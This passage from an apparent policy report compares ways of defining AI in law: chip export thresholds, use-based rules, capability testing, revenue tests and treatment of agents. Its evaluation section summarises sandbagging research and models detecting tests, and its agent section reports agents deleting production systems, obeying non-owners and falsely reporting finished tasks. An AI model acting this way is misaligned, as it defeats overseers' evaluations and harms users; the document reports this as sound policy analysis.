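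The H200 still fits the 2023 definition and still needs a licence; only the likely outcome of the application has changed. A rule can therefore become much stricter or looser while its definition stays the same, and a company that knows the definition covers its chip may still not know whether it can sell the chip.

The new conditions cover shipment volumes and customers as well as the chip itself. Under the text filed with the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the exporter ships to customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and this kind of check makes hardware attractive to regulators. The buyer must also vet its own customers, which laboratory tests cannot do. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that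 these customers include people who rent computing power remotely.

### The withdrawn control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to control a type of AI model directly. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, combined worldwide licensing of advanced chips with a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control applied to closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that several US laws use.

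The control exempted open models, whatever their training compute, and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Its scope would therefore have narrowed whenever someone published a better open model. The exemptions made sense because requiring a licence to export a file is pointless if anyone can download that file or a better one. But they also let a developer avoid the control by publishing a model's weights, which makes them available to everyone, including the buyers BIS wanted to exclude.

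Weights are also much harder to police than chips. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The sender can also copy it over the internet without shipping anything through a port, and still has the original afterward.

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives May 15, 2025 as the general compliance date for the rule. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and tell its officials not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

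The formal rescission took another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not be sure during that time which parts of the unenforced rule still mattered, because some parts restated earlier guidance. The November 2026 rule removed the entry for model weights and most of the rest of the unenforced rule. Nobody tested whether exporters could apply the definition or whether officials could detect a breach.

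### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A company can use a chip without buying it by renting time in a data centre in another country, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished model. The chip does not move, so a rule about exports to China does not apply, even though a Chinese developer gets much the same use from it.

In 2023, BIS cited reports of Chinese companies using data centres abroad and asked cloud providers whether they could identify customers who were developing powerful models. It also began to require a licence for chip sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they took delivery. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS restated this requirement on May 31, 2026. Quartz (2026) linked the announcement to doubts about whether Chinese firms operating in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire advanced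 chips. The requirement applied to chip sales, so it did not cover Chinese firms that rented computing power from a Malaysian company.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers renting. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. For H100s, that is

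12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

BIS had added up TPP before, in the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. Each buyer had to certify that it had not received a "cumulative TPP" of 26,900,000, or about 1,700 H100s. The new total measures what a customer can use rather than what a buyer owns.

The European Commission's working assumption is that chips run at half their peak speed. At that rate, 760 H100s would need more than eight years to perform 10^26 operations, but could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run, of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, in a little over 100 days. The threshold therefore allows too little computing power to train a frontier model, but enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best in the world at the end of 2024. As training methods improve, the same 760 chips will be able to train better models.

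Customers cannot avoid the controls by splitting work between data centres that are "linked", meaning that they share resources and balance workloads as a single whole. They might avoid the controls by renting from several unconnected companies, and Ansari warns that customers can divide their computing in this way.

A data centre can also come under the rule without receiving new chips. If it starts to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of some past arrangements "significant but contestable".

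The rule also includes an older kind of control. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips for companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

In its press release, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to avoid existing restrictions. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had used "for years" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

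### What the change concedes

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which is partly right, because the definition of the chip never determined the outcome alone. Export law has always depended on where a product is going, and since 2023 it has also depended on where the buyer is headquartered.

But the rule implies that describing the chip is not enough, because an H100 in Malaysia is the same chip whether a local bank or a Chinese AI laboratory uses it. The original controls relied on possession as a proxy for use, and cloud computing made that proxy unreliable. The main practical advantage of controlling hardware is that someone can inspect it at a border, but that inspection cannot show who will log in to it a year later.

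Verification is now much harder. Exporters can calculate whether a chip's TPP exceeds 4,800, but to establish whether a customer's ultimate parent is Chinese, they need to trace ownership records, perhaps through several holding companies. BIS also expects data centres and exporters to investigate indirect control.

An exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose posts on social media or products in online shops, adds a condition based on use. BIS explains that these systems do not pose the same threat. The exemption is sensible, but it shows that a definition based on chips alone covers too much, and it requires someone to know what a customer is computing. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network use, but telling a recommender from a language model is a different task. The software achieved that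 accuracy in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

BIS still relies on hardware, since the rule applies only to chips that meet the performance definition and measures access in TPP. Without those measurements, BIS would have to describe the forbidden activity in words, and data-centre operators would have to work out what counts as AI, as European banks do. It seems better to use hardware to define how much computing power matters and the customer to define whose use matters than to rely on the chip for both.

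### Objections from industry and researchers

Companies that commented on the 2022 controls complained that they were imprecise, though precision is supposed to be the strength of a numerical definition. One pointed out that the industry had no agreed meaning for "operations", so two engineers could calculate different speeds for the same chip. BIS agreed and replaced the measure with TPP. Another complained that a single controlled chip makes the whole computer controlled. BIS kept that rule because exporters could otherwise avoid the controls by putting chips into larger products.

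This makes the definition fairly hard to avoid by repackaging a chip, but only when the chip goes into a general-purpose computer. BIS does not classify DNA sequencers or network security appliances as computers, and exporters must classify such devices without regard to the chips inside.

Manufacturers that make chips to another company's design may not know how the finished product will perform. In 2023, BIS told them to treat an order from certain countries as suspicious if the product would have high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. These features are a proxy for TPP, which is a proxy for usefulness in AI. BIS later told manufacturers to presume that many advanced chips are covered, and the November 2026 rule leaves some designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

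Other commenters doubted that the controls would work. One argued that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China. BIS replied that designers of advanced weapons need supercomputers even if the weapons do not contain advanced chips. This answers the point about weapons design, but it also means the controls must cover general computing power, most of which has nothing to do with weapons.

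Ansari objects that the controls rely on regulators being able to check how buyers use chips after sale, detect diversion through other countries, and prevent restricted companies from renting computing power or pooling weaker chips, but do not give them the means to do so. BIS has since changed the law on renting, but a legal duty does not by itself enable regulators to detect violations.

In 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for proposals for hardware designed so that it could not join a large training run. Its example was a group of up to 256 AI chips that communicate freely with each other but exchange data with the outside at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. BIS suggested that such products could be exempt from the controls. Such a definition would depend on what the chips can physically do together, which is closer to the concern behind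 the controls than the speed of one chip.

A meter inside each chip could count its operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

That may be too slow. Hardware controls work while a few companies within reach of US law make nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari argues that this period is ending. One commenter on the 2022 rule said it had already significantly boosted China's own materials suppliers. BIS has tried to extend its reach by warning that using certain Huawei Ascend chips may violate US export controls, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report. TPP applies as easily to a Huawei chip as to an Nvidia one, but BIS has far less power to stop a Chinese factory from supplying a Chinese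 data centre.

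## Definitions by use, by tested capability and by company

US export controllers eventually considered the customer as well as the chip, and in one exemption they also considered the use. Other rules start from how a model is used, what tests show it can do, or which company built it. These three approaches avoid some of the problems with defining AI by its outputs or techniques, but they depend on facts that are often harder to get than a count of operations.

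### Leaving AI out of the law

Schuett, who objects to the term "AI", wants lawmakers to start instead from the risk they hope to reduce and define a rule's scope by the main causes of that risk. A cause can be a technical approach (such as reinforcement learning), an application (such as facial recognition) or a capability (such as physical interaction with the environment). A rule on facial recognition would then apply to both old matching software and new neural networks, and no court would have to decide whether the old software was AI. The drawback is that a legislature has to write a separate rule for each risk and can't pass one general law on AI.

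Nicholas Garcia, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues in the closing chapter of the handbook by Adams and colleagues that some laws prompted by AI need not mention it. Discrimination, unsafe products, deception and invasions of privacy are all older than AI. The technology makes them larger or harder to see but "rarely invents those risks from whole cloth". Laws against the harms themselves also continue to apply when the tools change.

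Garcia gives two warnings from history. Early US telecommunications law assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits, so regulators struggled to classify networks that send data in packets. Early internet copyright law assumed that a central company could take material down, which favoured large platforms over peer-to-peer systems, although lawmakers had never decided to do so.

Garcia also points out that laws that define AI often rely on other terms, such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision", to determine who has duties. If those terms are sufficient, a drafter may be able to delete the definition of AI without losing anything.

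The handbook's timeline offers some evidence that this approach lasts. After ChatGPT appeared, the OECD had to add "content" to its list of outputs, while the Algorithmic Accountability Act's definition of an automated decision system needed no change. But this evidence is thin. Congress never passed the bill, so no company tried to argue that the definition didn't cover its system. A bill about decisions also had less reason to cover essays and portraits.

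### Laws on automated decisions

Colorado's new law comes close to what Garcia recommends. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), it covers technology that processes personal data and generates outputs such as predictions and recommendations, but only when the technology materially influences a decision about employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education or essential government services. The output requirement excludes very little, so the law's scope depends mostly on which decisions the technology influences.

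This wording mostly avoids the dispute over logistic regression that has occupied European banks for years. A credit score is a prediction from personal data and influences a lending decision, so nobody has to ask whether the lender's software "infers". A grammar checker that corrects a letter to a borrower falls outside the law, but the same checker could fall inside it if an employer ranked job applicants by the number of errors it found.

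Much therefore depends on the words "materially influence". The National Law Review describes material influence as the tool playing a meaningful role in the decision, which leaves room to argue about whether a score counts if a loan officer glanced at it and ignored it. The legislature also reduced companies' obligations. Goodwin reports that the new law drops the requirement for impact assessments, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the remaining requirements as transparency, documentation and consumer rights.

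The regulations that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025 are narrower. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Human review takes a decision outside the definition only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. An earlier draft also covered tools that only helped a person decide.

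The same regulations address the complaint about spreadsheets that troubled New York's task force. They exclude spreadsheets, calculators and spellcheckers by name, but only as long as these tools do not replace human decision-making.

Under the EU's AI Act, any system, including a regression, must meet the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) before its use is considered. Annex III then lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A provider can show that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the outcome. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

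| Law | What brings the technology in | What takes it out | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | It materially influences a consequential decision | It plays no meaningful role | January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| California privacy regulations | It replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in a significant decision | A competent person with authority really decides | January 1, 2027 |
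| EU AI Act, Annex III | It is an AI system whose provider intends it for a listed use | It does a minor task and does not profile people | December 2, 2027 |

An employer might use software to score 500 job applicants. If a recruiter sees only the top 20, the software has rejected 480 people without human involvement, and both the California and Colorado rules should apply. If the recruiter reads all 500 applications with the score beside each one, and can overrule the score, California's rule probably doesn't apply but Colorado's probably does.

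Neither an applicant nor the software's developer can tell which of these happened. The employer knows in principle, but California's test depends partly on how carefully a recruiter considered each file, and a company can always add a reviewer who approves everything. A regulator would need records of how often reviewers disagree with the software. If they overturned 3 recommendations out of 10,000, it would be hard to believe that people were really involved in the decisions.

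Use-based definitions still apply when a product is renamed or moved into an office suite, and they cover a harmless tool when a customer puts it to a serious use. However, a system's use is harder to verify than a chip's performance or even the total compute used in training.

### A product sold for every purpose

Providers must meet their duties under the AI Act before putting a system on the market, so the Act determines the system's use from its *intended purpose*. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The credit-scoring example in the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 likewise describes the system partly by the decisions it is meant to support.

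Defining AI by its use works well for software with one job. To sell a CV-ranking tool, a company has to say that it ranks CVs, so a regulator can learn the tool's use from its marketing.

Classifying systems by intended purpose works badly for a general assistant that a company advertises "for all your work". An employer can paste 500 CVs into it and ask for the best 20. If "all your work" includes hiring, nearly every general assistant is a high-risk system, even when someone uses it to plan a holiday. If only the purposes a provider names count, a provider can stay out of the high-risk category by naming none. A recital of the Act accepts that general-purpose systems may be high-risk in their own right, but it does not specify when a broad slogan amounts to an intended purpose.

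Article 25 partly solves this by moving the duties. It treats anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk as the system's provider. The employer with the CVs might then have to produce technical documentation and a risk-management system for software it rents. The original provider must supply information and help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

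A disclaimer thus helps the provider keep hiring out of the product's intended purpose, and it removes the duty to help a customer who uses the product for hiring anyway. But sales materials count too, so a company that forbids hiring in its terms of service while advertising "shortlist candidates in seconds" has a weak case that hiring isn't an intended purpose. Its case is stronger if it doesn't mention hiring at all, and it loses little by staying silent when customers can work out for themselves what a general assistant can do.

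It is also unclear what counts as changing an intended purpose. Under Article 3(12), the provider specifies the purpose, so an employer that types a prompt has arguably not changed it, only used the product in an unintended way. The more sensible reading is that an employer that adopts the assistant as its regular screening tool has given it a new purpose, although one that screens applicants with it only once affects them just as much.

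### The case for naming the technology

Defenders of rules on the technology itself have a strong counterargument that some dangers involve no lawful use for a rule to regulate. Nobody markets a model for making pathogens, and a person who wants to make a pathogen is already prepared to break the law. A thief can also steal a model's weights before the model has any customers. In these cases only the developer can act in time, so a rule needs some way to describe the developer or the model.

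Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, mainly favour defining AI by use but leave some room for this reply. Tools built for one task, such as scoring tenants or job applicants, are mostly used in making decisions and raise similar worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can fit them all. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, which raise worries about unsuitable content, invented citations and security holes respectively. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, which Wang and colleagues consider poor proxies for most of the harms. They describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

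Legislators have confused predictive and generative AI in both directions. The New York bill that became the RAISE Act defined AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", although its provisions on stolen weights were plainly about generative models. New Mexico's HB 60 included generated content in its definition but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender could list the dozen factors in a credit score, but the developer of a language model could not do anything comparable for a paragraph of text.

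Wang and colleagues recommend that rules target uses and impacts, and that lawmakers adopt technical proxies sparingly, after weighing the risk, the benefits and the alternatives. They also want rules to cover the whole "risk chain" around a use. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether a person or an AI system designed them.

These conditions seem right, and they leave more room for compute thresholds than they first appear to. A compute threshold in a hiring law clearly fails them, since the harm is visible in the use and a tiny model can cause it. In a law on catastrophic risk, however, the possible harm is very large, the duties are mostly reports and plans, and the alternatives are incomplete. Screening DNA orders, for example, does nothing about cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. A compute threshold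 is a defensible proxy in such a law if someone keeps checking that it still covers the right models. Garcia accepts that definitions of AI are often unavoidable, so that chapter doesn't rule this out either.

### Designation by capability in the EU

The most direct way to find dangerous models would be to test what they can do. Article 51 of the AI Act is based on this idea. Its criterion is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". The better-known threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute only creates a presumption that a model has them.

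To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its panel of independent experts. It must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training, or the cost, time or energy it took
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
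- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users

Only the item on benchmarks and evaluations is directly about tested capability. The others describe how the developer built the model, what goes in and out of it, or how many people use it. A model could therefore qualify largely because it is popular. That is reasonable if the worry is one fault affecting thousands of businesses at once, but popularity has little to do with the risk from weapons.

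The Commission's power to designate models is meant for cases like DeepSeek's R1, a strong model trained below the threshold. The Commission could have examined R1 under Annex XIII without waiting for anyone to change the threshold. However, designation applies only to general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover a model that only designs proteins or viruses, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences.

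The Commission does not appear to have designated any model in this way yet. A developer whose model was designated would have the right to contest the decision and could ask for a reassessment after six months, so officials need evidence that would hold up in a dispute. That evidence is simpler under a compute threshold, where they can cite one number.

### What a test can miss

A model's capabilities are tested after it is trained. By then its developer may already be using it internally, and someone may have copied the weights. A law that relies on capability alone can't require security during the training run, because no one knows yet whether the law applies. Developers can forecast results from smaller models, but a duty based on a forecast would rely on another proxy for capability.

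The result also depends on how much effort the tester puts in. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the mathematics score of the small model distilled from R1 from about 50% to 80%, with no change to its weights. If a law set its limit at 70%, whether the model exceeded it would depend on how many answers the tester sampled. Better prompts, extra tools and a little fine-tuning can also raise a score.

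Failed attempts are weak evidence for a similar reason. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of independent attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. A legal definition based on capability therefore has to specify the testing effort as well as the score, and a developer that wants to avoid being covered has little reason to exceed the minimum.

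Wang and colleagues explain why this is harder for general-purpose models than for the credit score. A lender can test a score on past loans it held back from training. The test has an obvious target, it covers the cases the score will be used on, and another tester can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single target, so testers write questions meant to represent some broad ability, and success on them may be weak evidence of how well the model does real work. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues still described a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation".

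A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, a problem with no parallel in older kinds of product testing, except possibly cars that cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that prompts could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping up their scores on general ones. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Neither result shows that models do badly on purpose without being instructed to, but together they make a low score less reassuring than it would be for a machine that cannot detect the test.

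A high score is more reliable evidence than a low one, because models sometimes fail tests they could have passed but rarely pass tests that are beyond them, unless the answers leaked into their training data. That suggests using tests to bring models under a rule, but being more cautious about using them to exempt models. The EU does the first through designation and the second when it considers a developer's argument that a model above 10^25 FLOP of training compute is not really advanced.

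### Revenue tests and the case for regulating developers

California and New York both use a revenue test of $500 million to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding the test by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored California's SB 53, wanted the law to apply to "a small number of well-resourced companies", according to Miranda Bogen's chapter on the law in the handbook by Adams and colleagues.

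Revenue is much easier for an outsider to verify than training compute, because companies already calculate it, auditors check it, and listed companies publish it. It also reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance, though not the danger its AI poses.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that rules on the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it. Whether a company is covered would depend on characteristics of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development, rather than on those of a single model or use.

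Defining AI rules by company makes several problems with earlier definitions easier to handle. A regulator doesn't have to decide where one model ends and the next begins, or whether the compute for synthetic data counts. A large developer's distilled models are covered along with the models they came from. Much of what regulators care about is also company-wide, including security against theft, the treatment of whistleblowers, and the rules for using an unreleased model inside the firm.

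Spending is also a better trigger than revenue for this purpose, because it measures effort to build AI, while revenue can come from selling anything. In California, a retailer with $50 billion in sales that trained one model using just over 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer, but a laboratory that had raised $3 billion and sold nothing would not.

A revenue test also takes effect late, because SB 53 counts revenue from the previous calendar year. If a developer's sales jump from nothing to $100 million a month in January, it passes $500 million by June but doesn't face the heavier duties until the next January. By then it may have released several models.

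### A small firm with a dangerous model

Any company-based definition can leave out a small firm that builds something dangerous. Bogen raises this objection to SB 53, which can miss small organisations whether their models are above or below the compute threshold.

Some federal drafts widen the gap. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would count a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose text dates from July, a "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous 36 months.

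The table uses four invented developers to show how the tests differ. The last column applies the bill's spending figure without its revenue condition, which is closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan intended.

| Developer | California and New York | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | $1 billion in spending alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big laboratory: $10 billion a year in sales, $30 billion spent in three years, model at 3 × 10^26 | Large | Covered | Very large | Covered |
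| Research laboratory: no sales, $3 billion spent, model at 3 × 10^26 | Covered, but not large | Not covered | Covered, but not large | Covered |
| Start-up: $10 million a year in sales, $300 million spent, model at 2 × 10^26 | Covered, but not large | Not covered | Covered, but not large | Not covered |
| Biology firm: $5 million a year in sales, $10 million spent, model at 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

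The research laboratory is the most surprising row, because it spends three times the FRONTIER Act's threshold and may be training some of the most capable models in the world, yet the bill doesn't cover it. The laboratory has no customers, and the bill joins its two conditions with "and", so a developer must meet both the spending test and the revenue test. Changing "and" to "or" would cover the laboratory, but it would also cover companies with $50 million in sales and modest spending, so the revenue figure would have to go up.

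No test in the table covers the biology firm. Defenders of company-based rules can fairly answer that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the most expensive models, so rules on large developers give everyone else a warning. But that warning lasts only a limited time, because the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a little over two years on the middle estimate for language models, and distillation can shorten that time. Governments can use the warning to prepare for small firms, but afterwards people will need other protections, such as controls on laboratories and DNA orders or a power to designate particular models.

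### The federal proposals of late 2026

Congress ended the year with three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. They are a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the clearest example of combining the kinds of definition. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer's duties depend on the company's size. Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, also face assessments by licensed verification organisations. Capability also matters, because the framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has an ability that could cause a catastrophe, using a test the developer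 writes itself. Because size is measured on the first day of every month, a fast-growing developer would qualify much sooner than under SB 53.

The bill is weaker on keeping its thresholds up to date. It lets an official in the Commerce Department raise them by regulation, after considering advances in algorithms and hardware, but not lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, so the official could respond to them only by leaving it unchanged.

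The bill's definitions are also circular. Its thresholds are supposed to cover the models and developers that present "catastrophic risk", but it defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model, and it defines a frontier model by the compute threshold. Under a literal reading, a model at 10^24 operations can't present a catastrophic risk, even if it would help someone kill thousands of people. The bill's emergency power depends on the same term, so it wouldn't cover the biology firm's model. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes that power as the only means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

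The same summary says the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI. A narrow federal definition does more damage in a law like that, because states might not be free to regulate what the definition leaves out. By December, none of the three proposals would have overridden stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

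The SAFE AI Act's sponsors use looser terms for the companies and models it would cover. Their announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to duties for "frontier labs" and guardrails on "frontier models", without a figure for either. It also promises emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and a law "built to adapt as the technology changes". The Targeted News Service reported that the sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2. An emergency power worded around danger would in effect be based on capability, and it could reach a small firm's model unless the drafters tie it to a compute threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does.

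The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, Transformer reports. Mistakes in a definition matter more in an approval law than in a reporting law. Covering a harmless model creates unnecessary paperwork under a reporting law, but delays a product under an approval law. If an approval law misses a dangerous model, the developer can release it without approval. A developer would also need to know well before release whether it had to apply. It could work this out in advance from compute or spending, whereas a capability test gives a better answer but needs a finished model. An approval law could therefore use compute or spending to decide who must apply and testing to decide who gets approval, so that the uncertain test is used only when a regulator is already examining the model.

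## How each definition applies to AI agents

An approval law would require a model to be examined before its developer releases it. Much of what makes an AI agent useful or dangerous comes later, when another company connects the model to its own software and lets it act. That company may not train models or publish content, so definitions based on training or on content can fail to cover it even when its agent does serious damage.

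### What an agent adds to a model

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. Most agents put the model in a loop that alternates between reasoning and acting, as Hacker and Holweg (2026) explain in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*. The model works out the next step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input.

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a pair of shoes arrived damaged. The software gives the model this message and a list of *tools*, functions the model can call, such as one that looks up an order and one that sends money. The model replies with text naming the lookup tool and the order number. The software runs the lookup and returns the details. The model then names the refund tool, and this exchange repeats until the model reports that it has finished. *Memory*, which may be just a file of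 notes, carries facts from one conversation to the next. *Permissions* determine which calls the shop's other systems will accept.

An AI agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the model may ignore an instruction such as "do not delete files", or an attacker may override it. A connection with no delete function enforces the restriction. An agent that summarises someone's email, for example, needs permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything.

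Changing the software around a model can greatly affect how well it performs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own program while the underlying model stayed frozen. They scored the new versions on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in public software projects, and kept an archive of versions to build on. The share of faults the agent fixed rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and its score on a second test, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a step that generates several solutions and chooses among them.

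Some of that gain came from extra inference compute. The researchers also selected versions by their scores on these tests, which makes the chosen version look somewhat better than it is. But the model's training compute did not change, so a definition based on training compute would treat the first and last versions alike.

Tools also give a model new ways to fail. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked agents that had email, lasting memory and access to a computer's command line. The agents took destructive actions, obeyed people who were not their owners, and reported finishing tasks they had not finished. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025.

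### A refund agent under five definitions

Suppose the shoe shop has $20 million in yearly sales and customers in the EU, California and Colorado. It downloads the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The shop runs the model in a loop with tools that look up orders, issue refunds and delete customer records, and nobody approves individual actions.

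A definition based on whether a system "can create new content" covers this agent because the model can write text. That ability has little to do with the danger, since refunds and deletions are not new content. If the statute read "creates" instead of "can create", the shop might avoid it by removing the chat window and having the agent silently process a queue of forms. Either way, the shop has no duties under California's AI Transparency Act if it has a million or fewer monthly visitors.

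Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act covers the agent more directly, because the agent acts without approval for each step, infers from a message what to do, and makes decisions that change a database. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that develops a system in-house and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. The shop is therefore the provider, and also the deployer.

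The agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by what they do, and they class customer-service agents that process refunds as high-risk only when the agents are part of credit or insurance decisions. If the shop's agent is not high-risk, the shop's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. If the agent wipes the wrong records, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful, because the accidental destruction of personal data can be a breach under it, whatever software caused it.

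The compute thresholds apply to the model, not the shop. The model counts as general-purpose, but the EU does not presume that it poses systemic risk. Its developer therefore has only the basic duties, and Mayer Brown notes that some of the documentation duties do not apply when such a model is released under a free and open-source licence. The shop has not trained the model further, so the one-third rule on modifications does not make the shop its provider. Hacker and Holweg likewise conclude that adding prompts, tools or coordinating software does not normally make a company a model provider.

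As a result, the shop may know little about the model it relies on. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents widen the information gaps between model developers, system providers and deployers. The exemption for open models widens them further in cases like this one.

Colorado's law on automated decisions does not cover the refunds, because shoe purchases fall outside its subjects, which include housing, credit and insurance. California's rules don't cover them either. If a health insurer used the same agent to settle claims, both states' rules should apply, since the agent would replace the person who used to decide. A deletion is harder to classify. If the insurer's agent erased a record and the customer lost cover as a result, a court would have to determine whether the agent had influenced a decision about insurance or had only damaged the insurer's records.

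The revenue test in California's SB 53 has no effect here either, because it applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. The shop's revenue is far below $500 million, but even a retailer with sales of $50 billion could run the same agent and have no duties under SB 53.

| Definition | Does it cover the agent? | Who has duties? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can create new content" | Yes | Under California's act, nobody | The model can write, but the shop has too few visitors |
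| Article 3(1) | Yes | The shop | The system infers what to do |
| EU compute thresholds | Only the model inside it | The model's developer | Training took more than 10^23 FLOP but less than 10^25 |
| State compute thresholds | No | Nobody | Training took less than 10^26 operations |
| Automated decisions | No | Nobody | Shoe refunds are not on the list of decisions |
| Revenue | No | Nobody | The shop has not trained a frontier model |

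Of these definitions, only Article 3(1) gives duties to the company that let the agent delete records. That permission does not decide the result in any row, even though it determines how much harm the agent can do.

### Is an action an output?

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act covers a deletion by an agent better than the "new content" wording does, because its examples of outputs include "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". The OECD added "content" to its list of outputs to cover chatbots clearly, but its original list already included "decisions", the more useful word for agents.

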